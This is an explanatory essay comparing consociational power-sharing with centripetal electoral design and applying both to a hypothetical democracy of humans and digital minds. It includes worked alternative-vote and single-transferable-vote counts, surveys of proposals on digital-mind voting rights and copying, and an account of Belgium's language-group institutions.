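# Consociational power-sharing and centripetal electoral design for states shared by humans and digital minds

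## Two ways to govern a divided democracy

Consociational design and centripetal design are the two main remedies that political scientists offer for democracies split into lasting groups. Both aim to keep a democracy stable when one group can outvote another at every election. Arend Lijphart, a Dutch-born political scientist, set out consociational design in the late 1960s. It guarantees every group a share of power after the election, whatever the result. Donald Horowitz of Duke University developed the centripetal alternative from 1985 onward. Its rules, mainly electoral ones, reward politicians for moderation and for winning support from more than one group, so that the bargaining happens before the vote. In this literature, a group is one side of a lasting social division with its own political organisation; Lijphart calls it a "segment".

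The research concerns divisions of language, religion and ethnicity. In *The Importance of Consociationalism for Twenty-First Century Politics and Political Science*, Bogaards, Helms and Lijphart counted 346 journal articles on consociationalism between 1975 and 2018, four-fifths of them published after 2000. Northern Ireland was the most studied case. No published study seems to apply either design to a mixed state, meaning a democracy whose citizens include both humans and digital minds. A digital mind is an AI or emulated brain that has interests of its own or is widely believed to have them. A digital citizen is a digital mind with the vote. Whether any digital mind should have the vote is a separate question. If humans and digital citizens came to form opposed groups, the only evidence would come from human societies, so any conclusion about a mixed state would be an inference.

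### How majority rule becomes permanent

Majority rule works where the losers can expect to win some day by persuading a few of the government's voters to change sides. Horowitz (1993), in *Democracy in Divided Societies*, described what happens when birth settles how people vote. One group's party wins a majority of votes and seats, and the minority is completely excluded from power even though the election is free and fair. The next election won't change this, because hardly anyone in the majority will ever switch. Proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their votes, does not solve the problem, since it reproduces the same majority in parliament.

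Permanent rule by a minority can come about just as fairly. If one group makes up half the population and splits two to one between two parties, the larger party has a third of all votes. If the other groups scatter their votes among many small parties, that larger party can pick a junior partner from each group and run the country. First-past-the-post elections have a similar effect. Horowitz pointed out that Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won three large majorities in Britain on no more than 44 per cent of the vote, and nobody thought the other parties had permanently lost their chance to govern. If each British party had represented one ethnic group, the same results would have looked like lasting tyranny by a minority.

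Losing an election also has worse consequences in a divided state. Sisk wrote in *Power Sharing and International Mediation in Ethnic Conflicts* that a minority that loses an election loses its means of protecting the group's survival as well as its hold on office. In *Politics in Plural Societies*, Rabushka and Shepsle compared dominant majorities in places including Ceylon, Northern Ireland and Cyprus, and found that they denied minorities political freedoms and a proportional share of the public sector. Lijphart (2002), in *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000*, accepted his critic Ian Lustick's point that a cohesive majority in firm control can keep a divided country stable, but he doubted that the result should be called democracy or that it would last. In Northern Ireland, civil peace held for four decades under majority control and then broke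 down in the late 1960s.

Outbidding, in which parties within a group compete by taking a harder line than their rivals, makes compromise harder still. It starts from a shortage of what Sisk calls "floating" voters, people whose choice does not follow from the group they were born into. Without them, a party can gain votes only from rivals inside its own group. If its leader makes a concession to the other side, it wins no votes there, and a rival at home can call it a betrayal and promise to reverse it. The leader either matches the promise or loses seats, and the group's position hardens in both cases. Politicians on the other side then quote the promise to their own voters as proof of bad intent, and the same contest begins among them. All of this can happen without hatred, because politicians who want to keep their seats have reason enough to act this way.

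### Lijphart's guarantees

Under Gabriel Almond's classification of political systems, the standard one when Lijphart began his work, a democracy with a fragmented political culture should be unstable. Yet the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria and Switzerland were fragmented and stable. Lijphart's 1969 article attributed their stability to "government by elite cartel" (quoted in Butenschøn, *Conflict Management in Plural Societies*, 1985), in which the leaders of the groups agree to run the country together although their followers remain divided. On this view, peace does not depend on ordinary people coming to like one another. Lijphart even thought the groups' isolation from each other helped.

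Lijphart's 1977 book *Democracy in Plural Societies* described four tools. The most important is the grand coalition, a government that includes the leaders of every significant group. It doesn't have to be a cabinet. Butenschøn notes that the Dutch and Belgian groups never all sat in cabinet together, and that influential councils, such as the Dutch Social and Economic Council, gave parties outside the cabinet another way to take part in governing.

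A place in government does little for a group that loses every vote, so the second tool is the mutual veto, which lets a group block decisions that affect its vital interests, such as its language or schools. The third tool, proportionality, means sharing seats, civil service posts and public money according to group size. Some states instead use parity, which gives groups equal shares whatever their size. In a state of two groups, one with a tenth of the population can claim a tenth of the posts under proportionality and half under parity.

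Group autonomy, the last of the four, means that each group governs itself in matters that concern it alone. Federalism can provide this when a group is concentrated in one region. A group whose members are dispersed needs institutions based on membership instead of territory, such as its own school system. Leaders at the centre decide matters of common interest by consensus.

All four tools require a way to define the groups. A constitution can name the groups and fix their shares (predetermined groups), or it can let groups emerge from how people vote or register (self-determined groups). The strictest form of predetermination gives each group its own voter roll, so that humans would vote only for human seats and digital citizens only for digital ones. Lijphart prefers self-determined groups. He later advised constitution-writers, in *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (2004),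 to elect parliament by proportional representation from closed party lists, to have a parliamentary government, and to prescribe power-sharing in the cabinet in either ethnic or partisan terms.

Lijphart argues that leaders who can win outright agree to share power because they fear something worse. In *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, Lijphart (1998) listed eleven countries whose leaders set up power-sharing, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994. Most did so amid great tension and actual or threatened violence, and all but the South Africans did so without an earlier settlement as a model. He concluded that power-sharing was the rational choice in such circumstances and that politicians kept reinventing it for that reason. The economist Arthur Lewis had deduced much the same design in 1965 while thinking about the failing democracies of West Africa. The list is weaker evidence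 that power-sharing works, because it includes Lebanon, Cyprus and Czechoslovakia, where the arrangements later collapsed.

Lijphart never claimed that the design would succeed everywhere. He drew up a list of favourable conditions, which he revised several times before settling on nine in 1985. The chief ones are these:

- several groups of roughly similar size, none of them a majority;
- rough social and economic equality among the groups;
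- loyalties that all the groups share, such as attachment to the country;
- an outside threat or some other danger that all the leaders recognise;
- a tradition of compromise among leaders that is older than the settlement.

A small country and followers who defer to their leaders also help. Lijphart gives the most weight to the absence of a majority group and to economic equality. He treats none of the conditions as strictly necessary or sufficient, and critics such as Lustick have complained that such a flexible list is hard to test. The list still points to a risk for mixed states. If the only division that counted were between humans and digital citizens, one of the two groups would nearly always have a majority.

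### Horowitz's incentives

Horowitz thought that Lijphart expected too much of leaders. In Sisk's summary of Horowitz's work from 1985 and 1991, nothing guarantees that leaders will use their position to calm a conflict rather than pursue it, and a veto stops people from behaving badly but gives them no reason to behave well. Horowitz assumes only that politicians do what gets them elected. *Electoral Systems and Their Goals* (Horowitz 2003) adds that every electoral system reshapes a society's divisions rather than simply mirroring them, so the designer may as well choose one that reshapes them usefully.

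The mechanism is vote pooling, the exchange of votes across group lines, usually through lower preferences or joint candidates. A moderate party draws most of its votes from its own group, but it faces a hard-line rival there and may fall just short of winning. It can make up the difference with votes from the other group, but to get them it has to offer that group something publicly during the campaign. A moderate party on the other side is in the same position, so the two can trade votes. They reach the compromise before election day, so voters have a chance to judge it.

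The Indian state of Kerala is one of Horowitz's cases. Its four influential groups in the 1950s and 1960s were Christians, Muslims, the high-caste Hindu Nairs and the low-caste Hindu Ezhavas, and no one or two of them could govern alone. Politics settled into rival coalitions, each with some members of all the main groups. A faction that disliked its terms in one coalition could take its votes to another. Horowitz stresses that this was not a grand coalition, since the government always faced a strong opposition, and that Kerala had escaped the ethnic violence then spreading in India. But Kerala had four groups and no majority, which Lijphart would also have welcomed.

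### Two ways of counting ranked votes

Horowitz's favourite electoral system is the alternative vote (AV). Voters rank the candidates for one seat. If nobody has a majority of first preferences, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. This repeats until somebody has a majority.

In an invented district with 70 human and 30 digital voters, a hard-line human candidate has 37 first preferences, a moderate human has 33 and a digital party's candidate has 30. First past the post would give the seat to the hard-liner. AV eliminates the digital party's candidate, who came last. If 25 of those ballots name the moderate next and 5 name the hard-liner, the moderate wins by 58 to 42. A moderate who expected this would spend the campaign asking digital citizens for their second preferences, and would have to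 promise them something in return.

With different numbers, the outcome can reverse, and a larger digital minority can do worse. Suppose the district has 60 human and 40 digital voters, with 32 first preferences for the hard-liner, 28 for the moderate and 40 for the digital party's candidate. The moderate is eliminated first. If 20 of the moderate's ballots pass to the hard-liner and 8 to the digital party's candidate, the hard-liner wins by 52 to 48. Every digital voter may have preferred the moderate to the hard-liner, but AV never counts their second preferences.

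The dispute over AV is partly about how often voters and candidates behave as the theory requires. Fraenkel and Grofman (2007), in *The merits of Neo-Downsian modeling of the alternative vote*, accused Horowitz of making dubious assumptions about voters in divided societies and greatly exaggerating the evidence that AV produces moderation. Benjamin Reilly, a leading advocate of centripetal design, concedes that the effect depends heavily on whether election results are uncertain, districts contain both groups, and voters are already somewhat moderate.

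The single transferable vote (STV) uses ranked ballots in districts with several seats and gives roughly proportional results. To win a seat, a candidate needs a quota of votes, usually calculated by dividing the number of votes by one more than the number of seats, rounding down, and adding one. With 100 votes and three seats, the quota is 26. When a candidate has more than the quota, the surplus goes to those voters' next choices. When nobody reaches it, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, as under AV. The count below is for an invented district with 67 human and 33 digital voters.

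| Candidate | First preferences | After A's surplus moves | After E drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hard-line human | 40 (wins a seat) | 26 | 26 |
| B, hard-line human | 14 | 21 | 21 |
| C, moderate human | 13 | 20 | 26 (wins a seat) |
| D, digital | 21 | 21 | 27 (wins a seat) |
| E, digital | 12 | 12 | out |

A has 14 surplus votes. Half of A's supporters ranked B next and half ranked C, so B and C each gain 7. E is then last and is eliminated, and E's ballots split evenly between D and C. Humans end with two seats and digital citizens with one, close to their shares of the electorate. C won because of six votes from digital voters. If those voters had ranked only digital candidates, B would have beaten C by 21 to 20. A needed no votes from the other group. Bogaards argues in *Consociationalism and Centripetalism* that STV's lower threshold weakens the incentive to pool votes, although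 its larger districts are easier to draw so that they contain both groups.

### Where the models part, and what they share

According to *Ethnic Power Sharing* (Horowitz, 2014), consociationalists want a mandatory coalition of all the antagonists after the election, while centripetalists want a voluntary coalition of moderates before it. The choice matters most for hard-liners. In a grand coalition they hold ministries as long as people vote for them, whereas under centripetal design they sit in opposition, where they can attack every compromise and, if the voters agree with them, take power and undo those compromises.

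The two designs also protect minorities differently. Consociational power-sharing gives a minority a veto, which works even against a hostile majority as long as that majority obeys the constitution. Centripetal design relies on electoral incentives, which give the majority's politicians their own reason to seek agreement, but only while they need the minority's votes.

The two schools agree on more than their dispute suggests. Both reject plain majority rule, hold that institutions can change how politicians behave, and recommend federalism. Lijphart recommends it to give groups self-rule, and Horowitz mainly to split large groups and train politicians in local bargaining. According to Horowitz, both schools also assume that parties in a severely divided society will represent groups. Bogaards, however, describes centripetalists as wanting parties that themselves span the divide, which goes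 further than a pact between separate group parties. For a mixed state, the assumption Horowitz describes would mean planning for a human party and a digital party from the start, although nobody knows whether such parties would form.

### Objections to guarantees

Critics have long argued that consociational design hardens the identities it is meant to manage. If posts, schools and money come through the group, people have reason to stay in it and leaders have reason to keep them there. Fixed shares also go out of date. As Butenschøn explains the objection, any group that would lose from a revision can veto it, and the institutions themselves become a source of tension, as many believe happened in Lebanon. Lijphart replies that proportional representation lets groups define themselves, so a fading group wins fewer seats. That reply works for self-determined groups, but not for a constitution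 that names the groups and fixes their shares.

Dutch and Austrian history gives some support to Lijphart's view that consociational design does not always freeze a society's divisions. Both countries had closed religious and class communities that broke down under power-sharing after the Second World War, as religion weakened and a new urban middle class grew, and voters began to move freely between parties. Horowitz accepts this history but denies that it applies where birth determines group membership, because people can leave a church or a class more easily than an ethnic group. The division between humans and digital minds looks closer to an ethnic division than to the Dutch one.

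A second complaint is that when every large party governs, voters have no opposition to turn to if the government performs badly. Sisk reports the argument that Colombia's National Front, the closed power-sharing government of 1958 to 1974, helped to bring on the guerrilla movements that followed. Lijphart at first conceded much of this point but later withdrew the concession as greatly exaggerated. He found that consensus democracies, his term for a broader, related type, managed the economy and kept public order about as well as majority-rule democracies and represented minorities and women better. But he was comparing stable democracies, so his findings are little evidence about a state at risk of breaking apart. His more basic reply is that majority-rule democracy is not possible in many divided societies, which must choose between consociational democracy and no democracy at all.

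The doubt about leaders is harder to answer. The political scientist Steven Burg, whom Sisk quotes, blamed the break-up of Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia on regional leaders who used shared power and vetoes to paralyse the central government, although most voters did not want their countries to split. Leaders who agree to share power out of fear may also lose that fear. Horowitz argues that majorities accept guarantees for minorities only during brief periods of weakness, and resent those guarantees once they recover. Brian Barry, an early critic, argued that leaders can bargain far more easily over how to run a country than over whether it should exist.

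### Objections to incentives

Centripetal design leaves the minority dependent on the majority's moderates. A minority too small to win seats can only choose which majority politician will govern it. Sisk records the criticism that Horowitz's preferred electoral systems are majority rule in another form. Horowitz answers that representation without influence is worth little. A minority can hold its full share of seats and still lose every vote in parliament, but politicians compete to please it when its votes decide elections.

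Centripetal design depends on the majority staying divided. If one party unites the majority, it no longer needs the minority's votes, and the minority has no guarantee to protect it. Horowitz calls the slow version of this "degradation", in which majority politicians redraw districts until they need fewer votes from the other side. He believes this happened in Malaysia, and he has no easy remedy. Independent courts and electoral commissions could prevent it, but many divided states lack them.

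Electoral dependence between groups can also be one-sided. In the Federation, one half of Bosnia and Herzegovina, all voters choose the Croat member of the country's three-person presidency, and most of those voters are Bosniacs. They elected Željko Komšić, a Croat from a multi-ethnic party. A centripetalist could call that a success, but Croat parties protested that another group had picked their representative. Bogaards traces the trouble partly to a lack of reciprocity, since Bosniac votes decided who held the Croat seat while Croats had no similar say over the Bosniac one. A seat reserved for digital minds that human voters could fill would provoke the same complaint.

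### Systems that mix the two

Many constitutions contain elements of both designs. Bogaards examined Malaysia, Lebanon, Northern Ireland, Fiji, Burundi, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, and found both consociational and centripetal elements in all six. He sees no necessary trade-off between them, because consociational design is meant to produce inclusion and centripetal design is meant to produce moderation, and a government can be both broad and moderate. Sisk had argued in the 1990s that the two should be treated as a menu of options for negotiators.

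Burundi is his clearest case of the two designs helping each other. After its civil war, the country adopted a constitution with a consociational guarantee that reserves 60 per cent of National Assembly seats for Hutu and 40 per cent for Tutsi. But every party must put both groups on its list, so none can run as purely Hutu or purely Tutsi. If the result still misses the target, extra members of the under-represented group join the assembly without changing the balance between parties. By 2019 a third of the ruling party's deputies were Tutsi, although the party had begun as a Hutu rebel movement. The rule had mixed the parties, but the country had meanwhile become increasingly authoritarian.

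Elsewhere the parts may work against each other. A party guaranteed a place in government has less reason to court the other group before an election, and some scholars argue that this happened in Fiji and Northern Ireland. Other scholars credit the same guarantee with drawing Northern Ireland's hard-line parties towards the centre. Bogaards treats both claims as hypotheses that nobody has properly tested.

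The mix might also change over time. *Electoral System and Conflict in Divided Societies* warns that the electoral system best suited to ending a conflict may not be the best one for managing it later. Bogaards suggests that vote pooling inside a consociational system could help a country move away from the guarantees once it is stuck with them. As of 2014, Horowitz had found no country that had added a centripetal electoral system to an established consociation.

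## Why humans and digital minds might form a divided state, and what has been proposed

In late 2026 no country gives an AI system the vote, and several American states have passed laws that would impede it. Idaho denied AI legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee did the same in April 2026, after its House of Representatives voted 93 to 2 in favour. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the word "person" in Tennessee's code does not include artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware or "any type of machine". That wording seems to exclude emulated human brains as well as chatbots.

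Elections were among the sponsors' reasons. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions candidates in Wyoming and abroad who had tried to run AI systems for office. The Oklahoma House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March. Its sponsor argued that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The bill had also cleared a committee by late April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

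These majorities are weaker evidence of what people think about digital minds than they look. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) traces Washington State's bill to a vote in the city of Everett that gave the Snohomish River legal rights. A legislator responded with a ban that covered AI along with weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri share a list of eleven categories and definitions copied from Utah's law. None of the state laws and bills in the article's survey has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science.

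Researchers have not settled whether AI systems can be conscious. The Regulatory Review notes that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, but 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. The AI company Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain". The survey chapter *AI and Political Theory* (2026) still treats AI rights as a "contested possibility".

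### Who belongs in the electorate

Democratic theory offers two main tests for deciding who should have a vote. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle gives one to everyone who has to obey the law. Under both, whether someone qualifies depends on what kind of being they are.

An AI system that pursues goals has interests in a thin sense, because government decisions can help or thwart those goals. A virus has interests in the same sense, so anyone who would base the right to vote on interests, but exclude viruses, must say which interests count. The usual answer is those that come with a mental life. If the requirement is consciousness, a conscious digital mind would qualify, but so would a dog or a toddler, which suggests that being affected by government decisions is not enough to justify a vote.

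The all-subjected principle is ambiguous because "subject to the law" has several meanings. It might mean only that the law treats someone as a legal person, a status legislatures have granted to companies and, in New Zealand, to a river. On this reading, the American statutes also settle whether digital minds can vote, for as long as they remain in force. A stricter reading requires the ability to understand and follow rules. The strictest requires the ability to judge whether the law deserves obedience, which takes moral reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could reason morally or only imitate doing so.

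Two imaginary machines show how the tests differ. One can suffer but cannot form a political judgement, while the other reasons well about law and morality but feels nothing, so no decision can hurt it. A convincing claim to the vote would require the capacity both to suffer and to judge, and a digital mind that had both would have much the same claim as a human.

In practice, a state would have to decide on voting rights for digital minds without proof that they felt anything, and many humans might go on believing that they did not. Divided states have rarely faced this problem. In Belgium, for example, Dutch-speaking politicians do not doubt that French speakers have minds. Barry's warning about disputes over a country's existence seems to apply here too, because a party that denies the other side's inner life is disputing who belongs to the country.

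### What would set this division apart

Human groups grow through births and migration, usually over decades, whereas software can copy itself exactly as soon as hardware is available. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. Owners can also erase old versions and run the newest ones on the same machines, so most of the digital electorate could be replaced between two elections even if its size stayed the same. Fixed shares such as Lebanon's religious quotas would therefore go out of date far sooner than they do among humans alone.

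Even a census would be difficult. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*, whose responses raised the problem of telling one digital mind from another when a program runs in parallel, merges its memories with a copy's or lies dormant for long periods. No one drafting a power-sharing agreement has yet had to decide whether a million running copies of one model count as a million citizens or one.

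Makers can also shape what a digital mind wants, which could defeat vote pooling. If a company trained a million digital citizens always to rank one party first and never to rank its main rival, campaign promises would not sway them, and a politician who wanted their votes would have to bargain with the company. Makers could also use this power to produce moderate voters. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that giving an AI specific motives is not generally wrong, and they would prefer new minds whose wishes do not clash strongly with those of the existing population. Whoever decided what counts as a strong clash would also be deciding which kinds of voters are created.

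Digital citizens would need electricity and hardware to stay alive, and these may become much cheaper than the food, housing and medicine that humans need. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an energy budget that could sustain one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. They also consider a basic income for everyone. If the digital population grew quickly, equal payments would have to fall towards what a digital mind needs, which is too little to keep a human alive. Payments based on benefit would go mostly to digital minds, because the same sum would sustain more of them for longer. Proportionality is fairly simple when a state is sharing out civil service posts, but sharing out money this way in a mixed state could determine who survives.

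The speed of digital minds would cause trouble for any procedure that depends on waiting. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human thought. At a thousand times human speed, a four-year parliament would last 4,000 subjective years, and a two-week cooling-off period after a veto would last about 38. Participants in *Ideas wanted*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about democracy among emulated people, asked whether faster minds should get proportionally more votes. One objection was that speed costs money, so the rule would give the rich more power. Bostrom and Shulman worry that if revolutions and expropriations kept happening at their usual rate, but in digital minds' subjective time, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them.

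A digital citizen may also live on a computer that someone else owns. The owner could copy, alter, imprison or delete them without anyone outside noticing. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house such minds, including private machines. They suggest a digital inspector that would have full access, report any crime and then discard its memory of everything else. Such inspection is hard to reconcile with group autonomy, because human citizens would most want to check how digital minds copy and modify themselves, which looks like a matter for digital minds alone.

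### One vote for each mind

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must "either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation". They reason that if every new mind gets a vote and its maker can predict that vote, the election goes to whoever can pay for the most hardware, since creating voters becomes cheaper than persuading existing ones.

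A state could avoid this by denying new minds the vote, but if they met the same conditions as existing citizens, that would itself change the rule of one person, one vote. The choice therefore seems real, although each option includes very different measures.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes duplicates might have to share one vote with them. A citizen who made 99 copies would then have a hundredth of a vote, as would each copy, and the citizen would gain no voting power by copying. *Ideas wanted* contains the same idea and an objection to it: if the rule also divides property and welfare rights, a hundredth may be too little to live on. Another contributor proposed delaying a copy's vote until it had diverged from the original, much as children wait until they are 18. Someone replied that makers could design minds that never diverge. Vote sharing also fails to cover entirely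 new minds, and neither discussion solves this problem. A company that trains a new mind has not duplicated any citizen, so there is no vote to divide.

Shulman and Bostrom mention regulating the creation of digital minds by requiring a bond large enough to meet any new mind's needs, or by issuing permits under a quota. They defend such limits by analogy with human reproduction. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a reactor, they think most societies would restrict it.

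Both Lijphart's design and Horowitz's would work better with limits of this kind, since both need group sizes to stay stable for a few years. But whoever sets the limit also determines the balance of power. Under a mutual veto, digital citizens could reasonably claim that reproduction was a vital interest, and humans could say the same about not being outnumbered. Each side could then block any change, so the rule in force at the time of the settlement would remain.

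### Proposals for living together

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and digital minds that turn resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency: giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, or giving 99.99 per cent to the digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. Someone who cared only about total well-being would find the split about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. An ordinary human might find it at least 90 per cent as good as humans having everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth that even a tiny share would make humans rich. The split is attractive in advance to anyone unsure which side will win or which side deserves to. In a later paper, they see a plausible case for leaving existing humanity in control of a larger share, such as 10 per cent.

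This resembles the consociational practice of fixing each group's share in advance, but the shares do not depend on group size and follow neither proportionality nor parity. It also covers wealth but not political offices. A group with a small share of the money and no veto keeps that share only as long as the other group respects the deal. Shulman and Bostrom recognise this, and they consider stopping one side from trampling the other after the bargain to be the harder problem.

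One proposed solution is to create a supermajority of digital minds that want to uphold the settlement and that design later generations to want the same. This is closer to Horowitz than to Lijphart, since it protects the minority through the majority's own motives. But Horowitz's moderates court the minority only while they need its votes, whereas the digital majority would protect humans because its makers had built it to do so. That motive might outlast any electoral incentive, but a single generation could end it by designing successors that lacked it, and humans would then have no vote or veto to protect them.

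The plan also needs a designer whom both sides trust, and neither theory of power-sharing provides one. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is fair to engineer a new mind's consent. Few people object when parents teach their children to respect existing institutions, but many would object to altering a child's genes for the same purpose. The plan works only where digital citizens are the majority. While they are few, they are the ones who need protection, and for them Bostrom and Shulman offer a principle instead of an institution. It holds that two beings with the same functions and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They add that equal status need not mean identical treatment, and that some digital minds, such as illegally mass-produced copies, might face limits on their political power. They also suggest AI systems that would enforce permanent treaties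 between the parties.

Another proposal avoids most of the bargaining by separating the two populations. Humans would keep political control of Earth, and digital minds that want to govern themselves would control the rest of the reachable universe. These digital minds could visit, work and trade in human territory under some restrictions, but they could not vote there. Humans could still own AI systems that have no interests of their own and digital minds that are content to serve.

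That is group autonomy taken so far that it becomes partition. It leaves little room for dealing with matters of common concern, and there would be many, including energy, defence and the hardware on which digital visitors would run. Digital minds that stayed on Earth would live under laws they had no part in making. The arrangement would also depend on mutual respect between very unequal powers, of the kind that keeps the United States from invading Canada. That respect might weaken if digital minds came to think that humans were wasting resources that could support far more lives elsewhere.

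In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth holder of power in the constitutional order, alongside the people, the state and businesses, but not as citizens. This status is based on what the systems do and does not depend on whether they are conscious or deserve rights. The proposal borrows from James Madison's design for the United States in letting each of the four check the others. Local communities could refuse an AI system after an assessment of its likely effects. Humans could override its decisions where the stakes are high, and its authority would lapse unless renewed. AI could be barred altogether from some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims.

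The right of local refusal works like a mutual veto, except that only one side holds it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' examples of how AI checks the other three include moving faster than regulators and manipulating people's choices. A constitution would contain these dangers rather than protect them as a group's rights. The scheme suits a country where AI systems have power but no interests. It gives a digital citizen no seat, no veto and no self-rule, and it doesn't settle who is responsible when an AI system's decision causes harm.

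None of these proposals would give a politician a reason to seek votes from both humans and digital minds. Centripetal design has been almost absent from the debate so far, perhaps because the debate is mostly about who should hold wealth and power, with very little about elections.

### Where the line might run

The available forecasts suggest that humans would first disagree with each other, although most of these proposals assume a division between humans and digital minds. Caviola and Saad asked experts to imagine the world ten years after the creation of the first digital mind, defined as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and to assume that it was created by 2040. The median forecasts were that 60 per cent of human citizens would believe that digital minds existed, half would want to protect them from harm, and 30 per cent would support civil rights beyond that.

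The roughly fifty experts who answered these questions disagreed widely, and their estimates for protection from harm had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Their median estimate of the chance that digital minds' rights would become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics was 37.5 per cent. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample, recruited in early 2025 partly from people who already worked on digital minds, probably overrepresents people who think the subject is important.

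The experts' reasons for the split involve several divisions among humans. People who love an AI companion may want rights for it. Others will object on religious grounds, or because their business depends on cheap digital labour. Left-wing parties might hesitate at first because they distrust the technology industry, but eventually take up the cause. In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, a Google DeepMind paper, Bales and Gabriel (2026) likewise expect that some people will grow attached to AI systems and think them conscious, while others find the idea absurd.

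Bales and Gabriel favor public deliberation. People who disagree about consciousness may still agree on a policy. Someone who believes a chatbot can suffer and someone who thinks only that cruelty makes users more callous could both vote to ban its abuse. If the two sides don't favor the same policy, they may find a compromise that gives each something. Bales and Gabriel concede that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain. This drawback would be more serious if some participants thought a thousand times faster than the rest.

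Digital minds may not form a single group. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some would differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. An emulated human lawyer may have more in common with other lawyers than with a program that schedules freight. Some digital minds may be content to serve and want no vote. Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad gave a median estimate of 70 per cent for the chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would persistently demand civil rights, but 10,000 would be a very small share of a population of millions.

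A mixed state could therefore divide over digital rights, with digital citizens and sympathetic humans opposing the remaining humans. Parties would then include both humans and digital minds from the start. Separate electoral rolls for the two groups would do harm, because they would stop human politicians from seeking digital votes and create the division they were meant to manage. Lijphart preferred to let groups define themselves, which looks safer here than a constitution that names humans and digital minds as the state's two peoples.

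There are still reasons to plan for a simple division between humans and digital minds. Hardly anyone can move from the human group to the digital one unless brain emulation becomes common, whereas people can change their minds about digital rights. Disputes over energy or limits on copying would also affect each group as a whole, whatever its members thought about consciousness.

How divided the state became might depend largely on how digital citizens got the vote. If only 30 per cent of humans supported civil rights for digital minds, a legislature would be unlikely to give them the vote. A court might do so first, by ruling that existing guarantees covered some of them. Most human voters would then have a grievance from the start, and outbidding could begin at the first election, with a party that promised to reverse the ruling.

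### Ten million humans

To see how population numbers affect each design, suppose a state has 10 million human citizens and, at different times, 3 million, 7 million or 30 million digital citizens. Every citizen is old enough to vote and has one full vote.

| Digital citizens | All citizens | Human share | Digital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 13 million | 77% | 23% |
| 7 million | 17 million | 59% | 41% |
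| 30 million | 40 million | 25% | 75% |

One group has a majority in every row. If the parties divided humans from digital minds, humans would win every election in the first two cases and lose every election in the third. If the parties divided over digital rights instead, digital citizens could win with a much smaller population. Seven million of them would be part of a majority if 30 per cent of humans sided with them.

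One country could also pass through all three cases in turn. Growth from 3 million to 30 million takes fewer than four doublings, and copying could achieve that within a single parliamentary term. The same constitution might have to protect a digital minority at its first election and a human minority at its second. Humans who expected to be outnumbered would have a reason to accept strong minority guarantees while they were still the majority, since they would soon need them. Digital citizens who expected their numbers to grow would have a reason to agree to as little as possible and wait.

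## Belgium: equal numbers in cabinet and self-rule for each language group

Dutch speakers, most of them in Flanders in the north, are a permanent majority in Belgium, with about 60 per cent of the population. French speakers, in Wallonia in the south and in Brussels, make up about 40 per cent. The balance is almost the same as in the imagined state of 10 million humans and 7 million digital citizens. Yet Dutch speakers can't govern Belgium alone, because the constitution has given both groups a place in government since 1970. *Electoral Engineering for a Stalled Federation* (Deschouwer, Van Parijs and colleagues, 2009) quotes Lijphart's 1981 description of the country as "the most thorough example of consociational democracy".

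French speakers once dominated Belgium, although they were the minority. When Belgium left the Netherlands in 1830, its elite spoke French even in the north, and French became the only official language. During the nineteenth century Flemish campaigners began to demand equal standing for Dutch. After the Second World War Walloon coal and steel declined while Flanders attracted new industry, and by 2006 output per head was about €30,000 in Flanders and €21,600 in Wallonia. French speakers have reason to fear being outvoted, while Flemings have reason to fear the higher status of French and its spread through Brussels, which lies north of the old language line.

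### Sharing the centre

The cabinet has equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers, not counting the prime minister, who is supposed to belong to neither side. This parity gives French speakers, who are 40 per cent of the population, half the posts. By convention the cabinet never votes. Ministers negotiate until nobody objects, so either side can stop a decision. The political scientist Deschouwer and the philosopher Van Parijs think this convention merely reflects the government's need to keep its majority in parliament.

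Article 43 of the constitution, as translated in Constitute's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)*, divides members of the House of Representatives into a Dutch and a French language group. Members from Flanders join the Dutch group and members from Wallonia the French group, while those from Brussels choose by the language in which they take their oath. House seats follow population, so the groups' sizes can change, unlike their fixed shares of the cabinet.

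Most laws need only an ordinary majority. Laws on the structure of the state, such as those that set the powers of the regions or move a language boundary, need a majority in each language group and two-thirds of all votes cast. Suppose 90 Dutch speakers and 60 French speakers vote on such a law. If all 90 Dutch speakers but only 30 French speakers support it, it fails with 120 of 150 votes, because a majority of the French speakers is 31.

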